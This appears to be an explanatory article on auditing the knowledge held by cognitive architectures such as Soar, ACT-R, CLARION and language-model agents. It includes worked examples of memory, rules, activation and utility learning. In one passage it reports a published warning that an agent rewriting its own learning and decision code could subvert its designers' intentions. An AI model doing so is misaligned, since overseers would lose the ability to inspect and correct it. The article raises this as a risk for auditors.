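# Auditing explicit and implicit knowledge in cognitive architectures

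## What a cognitive architecture is and what an audit of its knowledge asks

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of a program meant to work as a whole agent that perceives, remembers, reasons, learns and acts. It consists of the agent's memories, the format of their contents, the learning mechanisms, and the procedure that chooses the next action. Some researchers build architectures to model human thought, while others want a general design for robots, game characters or tutoring software. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, report an estimate of around three hundred architectures and examine 84 of them. Two of the oldest and most widely used are Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and others have developed since the early 1980s, and ACT-R, the latest in a family of psychological models that John Anderson began in the 1970s.

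An agent's knowledge is separate from its architecture. *Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) compares the architecture to a computer and the knowledge to the programs it runs. It also compares the architecture to a building's foundations and rooms, and the knowledge to the furniture that people move in and out. Agents with different knowledge can share the Soar architecture. One flew simulated fighter aircraft in military exercises, and another controls an arm over a tabletop.

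An auditor needs this distinction because the two parts change at different rates. Soar's code stays the same until its programmers release a new version, so studying it once shows how every Soar agent matches rules and makes choices. It does not show which rules a particular agent has, and learning can add to those while the agent runs. Designers also draw the line between architecture and knowledge in different places. Soar, for instance, has no planning module, so an auditor has to look for an agent's planning in the rules in its memory.

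### Memories, rules and the decision cycle

Most architectures divide memory into types taken from psychology. Working memory holds what the agent is using at the moment, including what it perceives, its goals, and the intermediate results of its reasoning. Long-term memory has up to three parts. Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act, semantic memory holds facts, and episodic memory holds a record of the agent's past.

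In Soar and ACT-R, procedural memory consists of production rules, each with an if-part and a then-part. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 example of a thermostat made of four such rules, one of which turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. A rule fires when its if-part matches the contents of working memory, and its then-part changes working memory or starts an action in the outside world. In a loop called the decision cycle, the architecture matches rules, chooses one action and carries it out.

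In this example, a Soar agent runs a small wheeled robot with a gripper, and someone has told the robot to pick up the red block. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes rules for such robots and the phases in which Soar runs them. When the cycle of interest begins, perception has already turned the spoken words into symbols, other rules have fetched their meanings from semantic memory, and working memory contains the goal of holding the red block.

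In the input phase, perception adds a description of the scene to working memory, recording an object that is red, box-shaped and 7 inches away. During elaboration, all the rules that match fire in parallel. One rule adds the mark "close-enough-for-pickup" if an object is no more than 8 inches away. Another tests for the goal and the mark, and proposes the operator "pick-up" for this block ("operator" is Soar's term for an action the agent could take). If the block had been further away, a different rule would have proposed rolling forward. If two red blocks had been in reach, there would have been two proposals, and evaluation rules would have added preferences between them.

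Once no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Application rules for that operator write a command into the part of working memory that connects to the motors, and the output phase sends it to the gripper. Soar also stores a snapshot of the situation in episodic memory.

Soar keeps the mark only while the conditions that produced it hold. If somebody slides the block to 12 inches, Soar removes both the mark and the proposal, so an inspector who opens working memory a second later sees no sign of either. An agent with some practice also contains rules that no programmer wrote. If it has no rule that carries out "pick-up" directly, Soar reaches what is called an impasse and sets up a subordinate problem, in which it selects smaller operators that lower the arm or close the gripper. When this produces a result, Soar learns a new rule, called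 a chunk, that gives the same result at once in similar situations.

### What a neural network holds

A neural network stores what it has learned in another form. It consists of many simple units in layers, and each unit computes one number from the numbers that reach it, usually as

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

where the $x$ are the inputs, the $w$ are the weights on the connections, $b$ is a constant that training also sets, and $f$ is a simple fixed function. The result $a$ is the unit's neural activation, and it serves as an input to units in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay put until someone trains the network again. The neural activations last only for the input at hand: a picture of the block produces one pattern of them, a picture of an empty table another. In general no single weight stands for "red" or for "8 inches", because what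 the network has learned lies spread across very many weights at once. A language model is a large network of this kind, with billions of weights, which takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next.

### Symbolic, emergent and hybrid architectures

The usual classification follows from these two forms of storage. Symbolic architectures work on symbols with explicit instructions such as if-then rules. Emergent (or connectionist) architectures pass signals through networks. Hybrid architectures combine the two. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, symbolic systems take a great deal of labour to fill with knowledge and cope poorly with a changing environment, but they are good at planning and reasoning. They say emergent systems learn from training, but new learning can damage what was learned before, and the knowledge is no longer transparent. Hybrids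 were the largest group in their survey.

The boundaries between the three categories are not always clear. Only 34 of the 84 architectures had a label from their own developers, and published surveys disagree even about the well-known ones. Two surveys classify Soar and ACT-R as symbolic, while a third classifies both as hybrid. Much of the disagreement is about numeric data, which some developers count as symbolic and others do not. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count anything other than explicit symbols and their rule-governed manipulation as sub-symbolic, which makes both Soar and ACT-R hybrids. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (Serov, 2026) also classifies both as hybrids.

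For inspection the label matters less than where the unreadable part sits, and that differs from system to system.

Soar keeps nearly all its knowledge in rules and in graphs of symbols. It attaches numbers to some of them, for example to record the reward the agent can expect from an operator.

ACT-R stores facts as declarative chunks, each a set of named slots with values. Each chunk has an activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used the chunk and that influences whether the agent can recall it. Each rule has a number called its utility. When several rules match, ACT-R adds random noise to their utilities and fires the rule with the highest total. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes a separation between symbols and these numbers in both architectures, so that no rule can test or change the numbers directly. An agent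 that reported on its own reasoning could therefore list the facts it had recalled, but not the numbers that made it recall those facts rather than others.

Ron Sun's CLARION is a hybrid in a stronger sense because it contains actual neural networks. It divides both procedural and declarative memory into an explicit part made of readable symbols and an implicit part made of networks. Roughly, knowledge is explicit if it is stored in separate entries that someone can find, read and change one at a time, and implicit if it shapes behaviour without such an entry.

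Language-model agents are the newest kind of cognitive architecture. They are programs that repeatedly call a language model, turn its text into actions and feed the results back to it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because it offered no unified framework in 2016, though they expected it to play some part in later architectures. By their criterion, these agents are hybrids because they combine a neural network with readable records and ordinary program code.

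In 2023, Sumers and colleagues proposed describing language-model agents in the older vocabulary of cognitive architectures. They called their scheme CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents). It is a framework for describing and designing agents, not a piece of software. It starts from a similarity between language models and production rules. A production rule rewrites one string of symbols as another, and a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations of a text. The model therefore behaves like a very large set of rules from which the system draws at random, although nobody can read these rules.

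A language model by itself retains nothing between calls, so CoALA puts the memories around it. Working memory is a data structure that persists from one call to the next. Episodic memory stores earlier experience and semantic memory stores facts, both usually as text that the program can search. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. If such an agent ran the robot, the program would assemble a prompt from the instruction, a written description of the scene and any stored records that seemed relevant. The model would return a line of text, which the program would parse into an action ("pick up") and an object ("red block") for the gripper. Sumers and colleagues list several well-known agents that have no episodic or semantic memory, though. *MAPLE* (2026), a design for agents that adapt to individual users, still refers to the same four memories.

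The division between architecture and knowledge fits language-model agents less well than it fits Soar, where learning cannot alter the modules or the decision procedure. Some language-model agents write new code for themselves, and CoALA allows in principle for an agent that rewrites its own learning and decision code. Sumers and colleagues knew of no agent that did this in 2023. They warned that writing to procedural memory is riskier than writing to the other stores, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. If an agent has permission to edit its learning and decision code, an inspector has to re-examine the decision procedure after every edit.

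### Five questions for an audit

To audit the knowledge of such a system is to establish five things about it.

1. What does the system store? The answer is an inventory of rules, facts and records, and of any weights that have no readable entries.
2. Where did each item come from? A programmer may have written it, the agent may have learned it, or it may have arrived through a sensor or a document. The record of this is the item's provenance.
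3. Is it correct? A stored fact should agree with the world, and a rule should do what the task requires.
4. Are its labels true? A symbol named "distance" should in fact vary with the distance.
5. Did it produce the behaviour? An item can be present when the agent acts without having any influence on the action.

An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. If the robot's gripper closes on air an inch short of the block, an engineer looking for the cause might list the contents of procedural memory and find the rule that marks objects as close enough at 8 inches or less. The rule is fully visible, but the listing doesn't show whether a programmer typed the 8 or the agent arrived at it by itself, so the engineer doesn't yet know whether to look for a typing error or a fault in some earlier reasoning.

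Suppose the rule was learned. Soar writes such rules using derivation records, which show what each item in working memory came from. Here the records lead back to a fact in semantic memory, that the arm reaches 8 inches. According to Laird, Soar's current learning method ensures that a learned rule is correct relative to the reasoning it summarises. This doesn't ensure that the facts behind the reasoning are still true. If a technician has since fitted an arm that reaches 6 inches, the rule is wrong even though it was derived correctly. Laird also notes that neither Soar nor ACT-R keeps derivation records for what perception delivers, so the records can't be used to trace a rule back any further than the input from the sensors.

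With the old arm back in place, 8 inches is right again, but the grip can still fail if the number under "distance" is not the distance from the arm. This could happen, for example, if the vision software measures from a camera mounted further forward. The rule would then be correct as written, but its label would be false, and nothing in the architecture would detect the error. Laird explains that both architectures process symbols by their form, not their content, apart from a few built-in commands and status signals. A symbol's meaning depends on how the agent derives it from perception (known as grounding) and how the agent then uses it. An engineer could replace "close-enough-for-pickup" with "q17" in every rule, and the robot would move exactly as before.

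Even if the arm, the rule and the measurement have no faults, the engineer may be looking at the wrong rule. The mark was in working memory when the gripper closed, but a different rule may have proposed the grip, such as one that fires whenever the instructor repeats the command and never tests for the mark. Deleting the mark and rerunning the cycle would then change nothing. And even if a trace proves that the 8-inch rule triggered the grip, 8 may still be the wrong number.

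All of this assumes a rule that the engineer can read. The same robot could judge its reach with a neural network that takes the camera image and returns a yes or a no. An inventory would then yield a table of weights, with no entry for the 8 inches and no name that anyone could check for accuracy. In a language-model agent, a stored record might state the distance in plain words and even be in the prompt, but the model's answer might still come from its weights instead.

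## What makes knowledge explicit or implicit

Researchers call three different things "implicit", and the robot with the gripper could have all of them at once. The first is entailed knowledge. If the robot's semantic memory records that its arm reaches 8 inches and that the shelf stands 11 inches from the charging dock, it follows that the robot can't take anything from the shelf while it sits in the dock, though memory has no entry for this. Second, if the robot's program always checks the battery before it moves the arm, the order of the steps guarantees that the battery has passed the check whenever the arm is moving, so the robot needs no record of that. Third, if the robot judges its reach with a neural network, what it has learned about distance is stored in weights that it also uses for its other judgements.

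An auditor needs a different method for each kind of implicit knowledge. The auditor can find what the entries entail by reasoning from them, and can find what the order of the program's steps guarantees by reading the program. Neither method works on the weights. If an auditor reports only "implicit knowledge", the next engineer won't know which method to start with.

### Dennett's calculator and the chess program

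*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains and defends a three-way distinction that Daniel Dennett drew in 1982. An explicit representation is a physical item in a system. It has a meaning under some scheme of interpretation, and the system can interpret and use it. A system implicitly represents, in Dennett's sense, whatever its explicit representations logically imply. For example, a system that holds "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears.

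Spitzer's remaining category is tacit representation, and his example is a pocket calculator. Its engineers designed the circuits to conform to the rules of arithmetic, but the calculator computes 2 + 2 without looking up any rule. He contrasts this with a calculator that works from a lookup table, whose entries would be explicit. The two machines could give the same answer to every sum, so an auditor would have to examine their internal workings to tell them apart.

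Philosophers disagree about whether a system with only a tacit representation knows anything. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, points out that a rubber band follows the rule "if pulled, then stretch", but nobody thinks it knows the rule. Spitzer relies on Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. She argues that the calculator's circuits qualify because engineers built them to carry information about how to do arithmetic. But this argument may also apply to rubber bands. Manufacturers make them to stretch, and it is hard to say why a circuit carries information about how to add while the rubber carries none about how to stretch.

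An auditor can often avoid the dispute by recording a condition instead of a belief. The vision scientist David Marr proposed that the visual system works out an object's shape from its motion by assuming that objects are rigid. He did not suppose that the system stored this assumption anywhere. An auditor can treat rigidity as a condition for success, because the procedure gives the right shape for rigid objects and may produce an illusion for others. Knowing this condition is useful to an engineer whether or not the visual system "knows" that objects are rigid.

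Dennett's chess program is a harder case. A designer of chess software told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." This description predicted the program's play well, since an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Cummins describes several ways this could happen, each requiring an inspector to look in a different place.

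The program might contain a general rule that makes it set the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If those circumstances usually arise early, when that piece is the queen, the system writes the goal "deploy the queen" while it runs. This goal appears in working memory during a game but not in the source code. Cummins sets this case aside as boring because the representation is explicit after all.

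Suppose instead that the goal never appears. The program might consider its pieces in order, from the lowest-rated to the highest, and go to the next piece only if it finds no acceptable move for the current one. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, few moves score well in the opening, so the program gets to the queen too soon. Cummins calls this control-implicit information, because it depends on the path that execution takes through the program. The robot's battery check is another example.

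The flaw might also lie in tactics that have nothing to do with queens. The program could be poor at controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins calls this domain-implicit information and compares it to directions to his house that consist of left turns, right turns and a parked car. They identify his address only in combination with the streets. Similarly, an inspector would have to watch the chess program play good opponents to find the flaw.

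Lastly, the program might contain the line "if it is early in the game, then deploy the queen". Cummins argues that even then, the chess system doesn't believe that it should deploy the queen early. The system executes the line but can't use it as a premise or weigh evidence against it. The interpreter, a separate program that runs the chess program, does read the line. The same text can therefore be a representation for one system and not for another on the same computer.

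### Presence and access

Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, attributes to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn what he calls the classical view, that information is explicit if a distinct physical item encodes it by its form, as a sentence does. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argues that this view relies too much on the example of written language. A word on a page has a location and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when moved, and is immediately available to anyone who knows the language, and Kirsh considers this availability the most important of these properties.

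Being written down does not guarantee it. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" pick out the same number, but most readers have to do a calculation before they can get it from the phrase. Kirsh's standard is that a reader can extract the information in constant time. In the usual notation of computer science, if $T(n)$ is the time a read takes when the store or expression has size $n$, the read takes constant time if

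$$T(n) \le c \quad \text{for every } n$$

for some fixed $c$. Explicitness then becomes a matter of degree, since some information takes a little computation to extract and some takes a lot. It also depends on the reader. Someone who has memorised the powers of five gets the number from the phrase almost as fast as from the numeral.

Kirsh seems to have kept the requirement of a distinct item and added the requirement that it be available. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin dropped the requirement of a distinct item, so on their view even knowledge in a network's weights counts as explicit if the system can use it easily and for many purposes. Steiner objects that this describes what the system can do, not what it contains. A specialised part of the visual system might hold a definite item that affects behaviour but that no other part can reach, and Clark and Clapin's view would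 not count it as explicit. Their view also fails to distinguish information a system could use from information it is using now.

Steiner's own definition is that a system explicitly represents some content at a given time if it has a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content at that time. The structure can span many neurons and share some of them with other structures, but if exactly the same set of neurons or connections carries two contents, neither content is explicit. A pattern of neural activations may pass this test, but network weights usually fail it because the same weights store many things at once. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also has a structural requirement, but treats explicitness as a continuous scale.

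Even in neural activations, some knowledge may have no distinct structure. In the early 2020s, many researchers hoped to break down everything a network does into linear directions, meaning fixed weighted combinations of neural activations, each with its own function. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues against this using Dennett's notion of tacit representation. A network could choose good chess moves without any component that stands for a rule of good play. In a later review, the author wrote that the title should have been more confident and that the view it criticized had since become much less common. That is one researcher's impression, but the argument shows that a search for separate features could fail even when the network has the knowledge.

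### What people can report

Psychologists can usually question the people they study. They count knowledge as explicit if a person can bring it to mind and express it, and as implicit if it affects what the person does but the person can't report it.

Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner gave the distinction between explicit and implicit knowledge a theoretical basis in 1999. On their account, someone who knows a fact has an internal representation of it and uses it as knowledge and not, say, as a wish. The explicit part is whatever some internal state has the function of indicating. The rest stays implicit in how the person uses that state. Knowledge can therefore be more or less explicit. A person looking at a cat might represent only "cat", or "this is a cat", or "I know that this is a cat". Dienes and Perner's *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction* links the fullest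 degree of explicitness to consciousness through the theory that a mental state is conscious if the person has a further thought about being in that state. Overskeid (1999), in *What is special about "implicit" and "explicit"?*, found the analysis interesting but doubted that these two words were the best basis for it.

Arthur Reber's experiments with artificial grammars are the best-known test of this distinction. Volunteers saw letter strings such as "aaba" and "bba", some following a set of rules for combining letters and others random. They judged which strings followed the rules, and the experimenter told them whether they were right. Then they judged new strings. Volunteers who could state a rule and had used it successfully had explicit knowledge. Reber credited implicit knowledge to those who judged the strings consistently but could give no rule, or gave one that did not match their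 answers.

Two later criteria replace the question about the rule with a question about how sure the volunteer is of each answer. By the guessing criterion, knowledge is implicit if people do better than chance on the answers they call guesses. By the zero-correlation criterion, it is implicit if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. If a volunteer gets 65% of strings right when certain and 65% right when guessing, the volunteer is using the knowledge but can't tell when. In Dienes and Perner's terms, both criteria test whether people represent the fact that they know something, not whether they represent the content.

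The main objection to all these tests is that a report may miss knowledge that the person has. A volunteer who has noticed only that strings often begin with "aa" can beat chance on some strings, but may not think this worth mentioning when asked for "the rule". People also differ in what they mean by a guess, and some use the word for any answer they would not bet on. Recall can also depend on circumstances, since some people can remember a telephone number only with the phone in their hand. Confidence ratings capture more than a single question about the rule does, but they don't remove the problem. A failure to report is good evidence of implicit knowledge only if the question was about the information the person used and the test would have detected weak conscious knowledge.

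Asking for a report can also change performance. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, describe an experiment by Stanley and colleagues from 1989 in which volunteers ran a simulated sugar factory. On each trial they set the size of the workforce, $W$, on a scale of twelve levels and tried to keep production at a target. The program computed production as

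$$P = 2W - P_1 + N$$

where $P_1$ is the previous production level and $N$ is random noise of at most one level. Volunteers without instructions came within one level of the target on about 2.0 of every ten trials. Those who had to explain their thinking after every ten trials managed about 2.6. A group that received a rule of thumb, to choose the level halfway between current production and the target, managed 4.0. Without the noise this rule is exactly right, because solving the equation for a target $T$ gives $W = (T + P_1)/2$. The group that explained its thinking had no such help, yet it still did better than the group without instructions. Slusarz and Sun conclude that most tasks involve both kinds of learning.

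Ron Sun uses accessibility to separate the explicit and implicit parts of CLARION. Each unit in the explicit part has a label, while the units in the implicit part, a network, mostly mean nothing individually. Slusarz and Sun add that the network's knowledge is less accessible but not wholly inaccessible, since it can be reached by indirect methods. They also say that procedural knowledge in cognitive architectures is generally inaccessible, which puts production rules roughly on the implicit side. But an engineer can print and read every production rule in a Soar or ACT-R agent. The two views differ only because Sun is concerned with what the agent can access, while the engineer wants to know what a person can access.

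### Memory in language models

The newest definition comes from engineering. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, call a memory explicit if it has an independent and controllable interface for storage or retrieval, and implicit if it is a by-product of the model's ordinary computation and has no such interface. This definition doesn't refer to consciousness or reports.

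Their clearest borderline case is the key-value cache. As a language model reads a text, it computes two lists of numbers for each token (a word or word fragment), a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and keeps them so that it doesn't have to compute them again. To process the next token, it computes a query $q$, compares it with every key, and mixes the values accordingly:

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

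where $d$ is the length of a key. The cache is a real block of numbers (a tensor) that an engineer can find in the computer's memory. Zhoubian and colleagues still count it as implicit, because the model's design fixes how the model reads it, and the cache has no addressing or update control of its own. Yet they also list methods that decide which entries to admit to a memory and which to evict, and one of their examples, StreamingLLM, is a system that works on this cache. Where software can throw out single entries, the cache has at least some control over its contents, so the boundary is not sharp.

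An auditor who learns that a model has "explicit memory" in this sense can't assume that the memory contains anything readable. Zhoubian and colleagues include modules made of trained weights, such as Titans, which updates some of its parameters during use. They also include mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects a few sub-networks for each token. The survey leaves out ordinary pretrained weights and the memory stores that language-model agents keep outside the model, though a searchable store of text would clearly meet its definition.

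### Cases that divide the definitions

Dennett counts the conclusion that the docked robot can't reach the shelf as implicit. It is not explicit by Steiner's definition or by Dienes and Perner's, because nothing in the robot has the function of indicating it. By Kirsh's standard, whether it is explicit depends on how much computation the robot needs to derive it from the two facts. Calling it implicit knowledge also groups a conclusion that takes a second to reach with a native speaker's grammar, which few speakers can state however long they think about it.

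An agent will never draw every conclusion that follows from its entries, because any set of facts has endless logical consequences and a designer may limit how many steps of inference the agent takes. It can also reach results that its entries don't logically imply, for example by calling a built-in arithmetic routine. An auditor therefore has to say whether a claim about entailed knowledge means that the knowledge follows from the entries or that the agent would work it out in time to act on it.

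Suppose an agent has 100,000 readable production rules. At one minute per rule, a person would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all. By Kirsh's standard, the rule base as a whole is not explicit to that person, because the time to find an answer by reading grows with the number of rules. A search tool makes any single rule easy to find, but it helps less with a question such as whether the gripper can ever close while someone's hand is in the way. The answer depends on the combined effect of many rules and is not stated in any one of them.

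Suppose the memory store of a language-model agent contains the note "The new arm reaches 6 inches", but the agent's searches never return it. The note is explicit on the classical view, and also by the survey's definition, since the store has an interface for retrieval. On the access view, whether the note is explicit depends on whether the agent could find it with a suitable query. By Steiner's definition, the stored sentence could count as explicit in the store, but nothing in the model's own processing carries its content yet. In an audit, it is best to check separately whether the note is in the store, whether the agent's own search can return it, and whether it was in the prompt when the agent acted.

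### Several properties and more than one reader

These cases are hard because "explicit" covers four properties. An item is separate if it has a structure of its own, readable if someone can tell what it means without running the system, addressable if someone can go straight to it, and editable if someone can change it without changing anything else. A sentence in a notebook has all four, which is probably why people treat them as one. In a computer, an item can have some of them without the others. The table shows which properties an item usually has for an engineer with full access to the system.

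| Item | Separate | Readable | Addressable | Editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Note that the agent never retrieves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion that nobody has drawn | no | only after someone derives it | no | only through the facts behind it |
| What the order of steps guarantees | no | only by working through the program | no | only by changing the program |
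| Key-value cache | partly: one entry per token, but entries also reflect earlier text | not directly | by position | an engineer can delete an entry, but can't easily rewrite its meaning |
| Knowledge across network weights | no | no | no | not one item at a time |

Knowledge that is explicit to a person may not be explicit to the agent that uses it. A Soar agent runs its production rules but can't look them up as facts, and a language model can't use a note until the note is in its prompt. Calling knowledge explicit is therefore incomplete without naming the reader. In an audit the reader is normally a person, so production rules count as explicit even though the agent can't inspect them. If the agent has to explain its own behaviour, however, it can draw only on what it can access, and may leave out a rule that any engineer could read.

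## How hybrid systems store knowledge in symbols, numbers and networks

An engineer could print out every rule and record that a hybrid agent holds, but how well they could predict the agent's behaviour from the printout depends on how the architecture connects these symbols to the rest of the system. ACT-R and Soar attach numbers to the symbols, CLARION runs a neural network beside them, and some recent designs use a language model in place of that network.

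### Activation in ACT-R

The rules of an ACT-R agent match only against the buffers of modules such as declarative memory and vision, and each buffer holds at most one declarative chunk. To use a fact from memory, a rule sends the declarative memory module a partial description of it, and the module puts a matching chunk in its buffer. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) explains that activation determines which chunk the module returns if several match, and how long the retrieval takes.

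Suppose the robot with the gripper runs on ACT-R and has two records of its arm's reach. A technician entered the correct figure, 6 inches, 100 seconds ago, and the robot hasn't used that record since. The robot read "8 inches" in an outdated manual 25 seconds ago and has recalled it twice, 4 seconds ago and 1 second ago. In a printout, the two records look alike except for the figure.

Activation starts from a base level that reflects past use. Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives it as

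$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

where $t_k$ is the time in seconds since the $k$-th use of chunk $i$, and $d$ sets how fast the effect of a use fades. With the usual value, $d = 0.5$, each use contributes $1/\sqrt{t}$. For the 8-inch record the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, so its base-level activation is ln(1.7), or about 0.53. For the 6-inch record the sum is 0.1 and the activation about −2.30.

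ACT-R adds random noise to the activation and recalls the chunk only if the result is above a threshold $\tau$. The probability of recall is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}}$$

where $A_i$ is the chunk's total activation before the noise and $s$ sets the size of the noise. *Run ACT-R Simulation*, a web page for running ACT-R models, gives 0 as the default threshold and recommends noise between 0.2 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0 and noise of 0.4, the recall probability is about 0.79 for the 8-inch record and 0.003 for the 6-inch record. When a rule asks for the arm's reach, it will nearly always get the wrong figure or nothing. Each recall also counts as a use, which makes the wrong record easier to recall the next time.

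The agent's current goal can change this. Brasoveanu's full equation adds a term for context:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

The sum runs over the elements of the current goal. $W_j$ is the attention given to element $j$, an equal share of a fixed total $W$. $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between element $j$ and chunk $i$, roughly the logarithm of how many times more likely the agent is to need the chunk when that element is present. Suppose $W$ is 1 and the agent is 20 times as likely to need the 6-inch record when "new arm" is part of the goal. The association is then ln(20), or about 3.0. The table shows how context and time affect the two records, with the same threshold and noise as before.

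| Record and situation | Activation | Probability of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 8 inches, now | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 8 inches, after another minute without use | −1.02 | 0.07 |
| 6 inches, now | −2.30 | 0.003 |
| 6 inches, now, with "new arm" as the only element of the goal | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 6 inches, now, with "new arm" and one unrelated element in the goal | −0.80 | 0.12 |

The text of both records is the same throughout. Even an element unrelated to the arm reduces the chance of recalling the right figure, because it takes half the attention.

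The settings of the whole agent matter too. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), a set of notes on ACT-R's tutorial, describes a model with a threshold of −2 and noise of 0.5. With those settings, the 6-inch record would have a recall probability of about 0.35 even without help from the goal. The notes also describe a task where the model has to remember which number goes with each cue. With activation switched off, the model is right every time from the second trial on and always takes the same time, whereas with activation on it behaves more like a person. The rules and facts are the same in both cases, so the errors and delays come entirely from the activation numbers.

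A complete printout of an ACT-R agent's facts therefore shows what the agent could recall, but not what it will recall. The numbers that determine recall are fairly easy to get, because they are ordinary values in the program and ACT-R can print a trace of them. But an activation is correct only for the moment when the software computed it. Recording the times at which the agent used each chunk, the contents of the goal, and the settings for threshold, noise and decay is more useful, because an engineer can then calculate the activation at any moment. Because of the noise, the engineer can calculate only a probability unless the log also includes the random numbers.

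### Utility in ACT-R

Each ACT-R rule has a utility, which the agent learns from rewards. *Introduction to ACT R*, a course page, gives the current update as

$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(R - \Delta t - U)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\Delta t$ is the time between the selection of the rule and the reward, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. According to *Utility Learning* (2020), more notes on the tutorial, the default learning rate is 0.2. The update applies to all the rules that the agent has selected since the previous reward.

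If the robot gets a reward of 10 for holding the block, a rule that closed the gripper 2 seconds earlier receives 10 − 2 = 8. If the rule's utility was 0, it rises to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. After the next identical success it is 1.6 + 0.2 × (8 − 1.6) = 2.88, and over many successes it approaches 8. A rule that turned the robot towards the block 12 seconds before the reward receives −2, so its utility falls below zero, even if the robot could not have reached the block without turning. A low utility may mean only that a rule fires long before the reward, so an auditor should compare it with the utilities of competing rules, not with those of all the agent's rules.

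*Utility Learning* gives an example of such competition. The task is to make a stick of a given length, either by adding sticks to a short one or by sawing pieces off one that is too long. If one starting stick is clearly closer to the target, three rules match at once. One picks the strategy that looks better, and the other two each pick a fixed strategy whatever the lengths. A printout would show that all three rules apply and conflict, but which one fires depends on the utilities and the noise.

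An earlier version of ACT-R, described by Belavkin and Ritter (2003), calculated a rule's utility differently, as $PG - C$, where $P$ is the rule's past rate of success, $C$ is the time it takes, and $G$ is the value of the goal. They compare a rule that succeeds half the time and takes 5 units of time with one that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 10. With $G$ = 20, the utilities are 5 and 8, and at their noise level the agent chooses the more reliable rule about 89% of the time. Lowering $G$ to 10 changes neither rule, but it makes the utilities 0 and −1 and reverses the agent's usual choice, so that it picks the faster rule about two times in three.

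*Introduction to ACT R* says that no strong theory or evidence favours any particular method of learning utilities. *6 simple utility learning* explains that the Python version of ACT-R offers several, including the one CLARION uses. The same rules and rewards could therefore produce different utilities in two implementations, so the printout needs to name the version.

### Numeric preferences in Soar

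Soar stores its learned numbers in its rules. Besides symbolic preferences, its evaluation rules can give an operator a numeric preference, which estimates the future reward from choosing that operator in the current situation. Laird suggests a set of these rules for a robot approaching an object. Each rule tests for a certain distance and angle and gives a value to one movement, such as rolling forward fast.

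Several numeric rules can match the same operator, and Soar adds up their values. Suppose "roll forward fast" gets 0.3 from a rule that tests the distance and 0.5 from a rule that tests the angle, for a total of 0.8. "Roll forward slowly" totals 0.7. An engineer who reads only one of these rules can't tell which movement has the higher total.

After an operator has run, Soar compares its total, $Q$, with what followed:

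$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r + \gamma Q' - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $Q'$ is the total for the next operator selected, and $\gamma$ is a discount on future reward. This is one of two versions that Soar supports. Soar applies the change to the rules that supplied the values. Suppose the robot rolls forward fast and knocks the block away, for a reward of −1, and the next operator has a total of 0.2. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the total for rolling fast drops from 0.8 to about 0.64. After this one accident, the robot prefers to roll slowly, although the if-parts of its rules haven't changed.

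An ACT-R agent uses utilities whenever its rules compete, but Soar uses the learned numbers only if the other preferences don't settle the choice. Laird points out that programmers can therefore write ordinary evaluation rules that prevent collisions from the start, and use the numbers only to choose among the remaining movements. If symbolic preferences settle a choice, an auditor can explain it from a printout without the numbers. Otherwise the auditor needs the values as they stood at that moment, because a later listing may contain different ones. Even the right values don't show which rewards produced them, since a total of 0.64 could come from one bad accident or from many mediocre results.

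Soar's semantic memory also contains numbers. It uses activation, a mechanism taken from ACT-R, to choose between matching concepts. A request for "bank" may therefore return the financial meaning if the agent used it recently, or the edge of a river if the agent is thinking about canoeing.

### CLARION's two levels

In ACT-R and Soar, the numbers influence which symbols the agent uses, but they contain no instructions. CLARION's networks can choose an action without any rule. *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) describes CLARION's four subsystems: one for action, one for reasoning and memory for facts, one for motivation, and one that regulates the other three. Each has an explicit top level and an implicit bottom level. The details below concern the action subsystem and come from *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of slides by CLARION developers Wilson,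 Helie and Sun.

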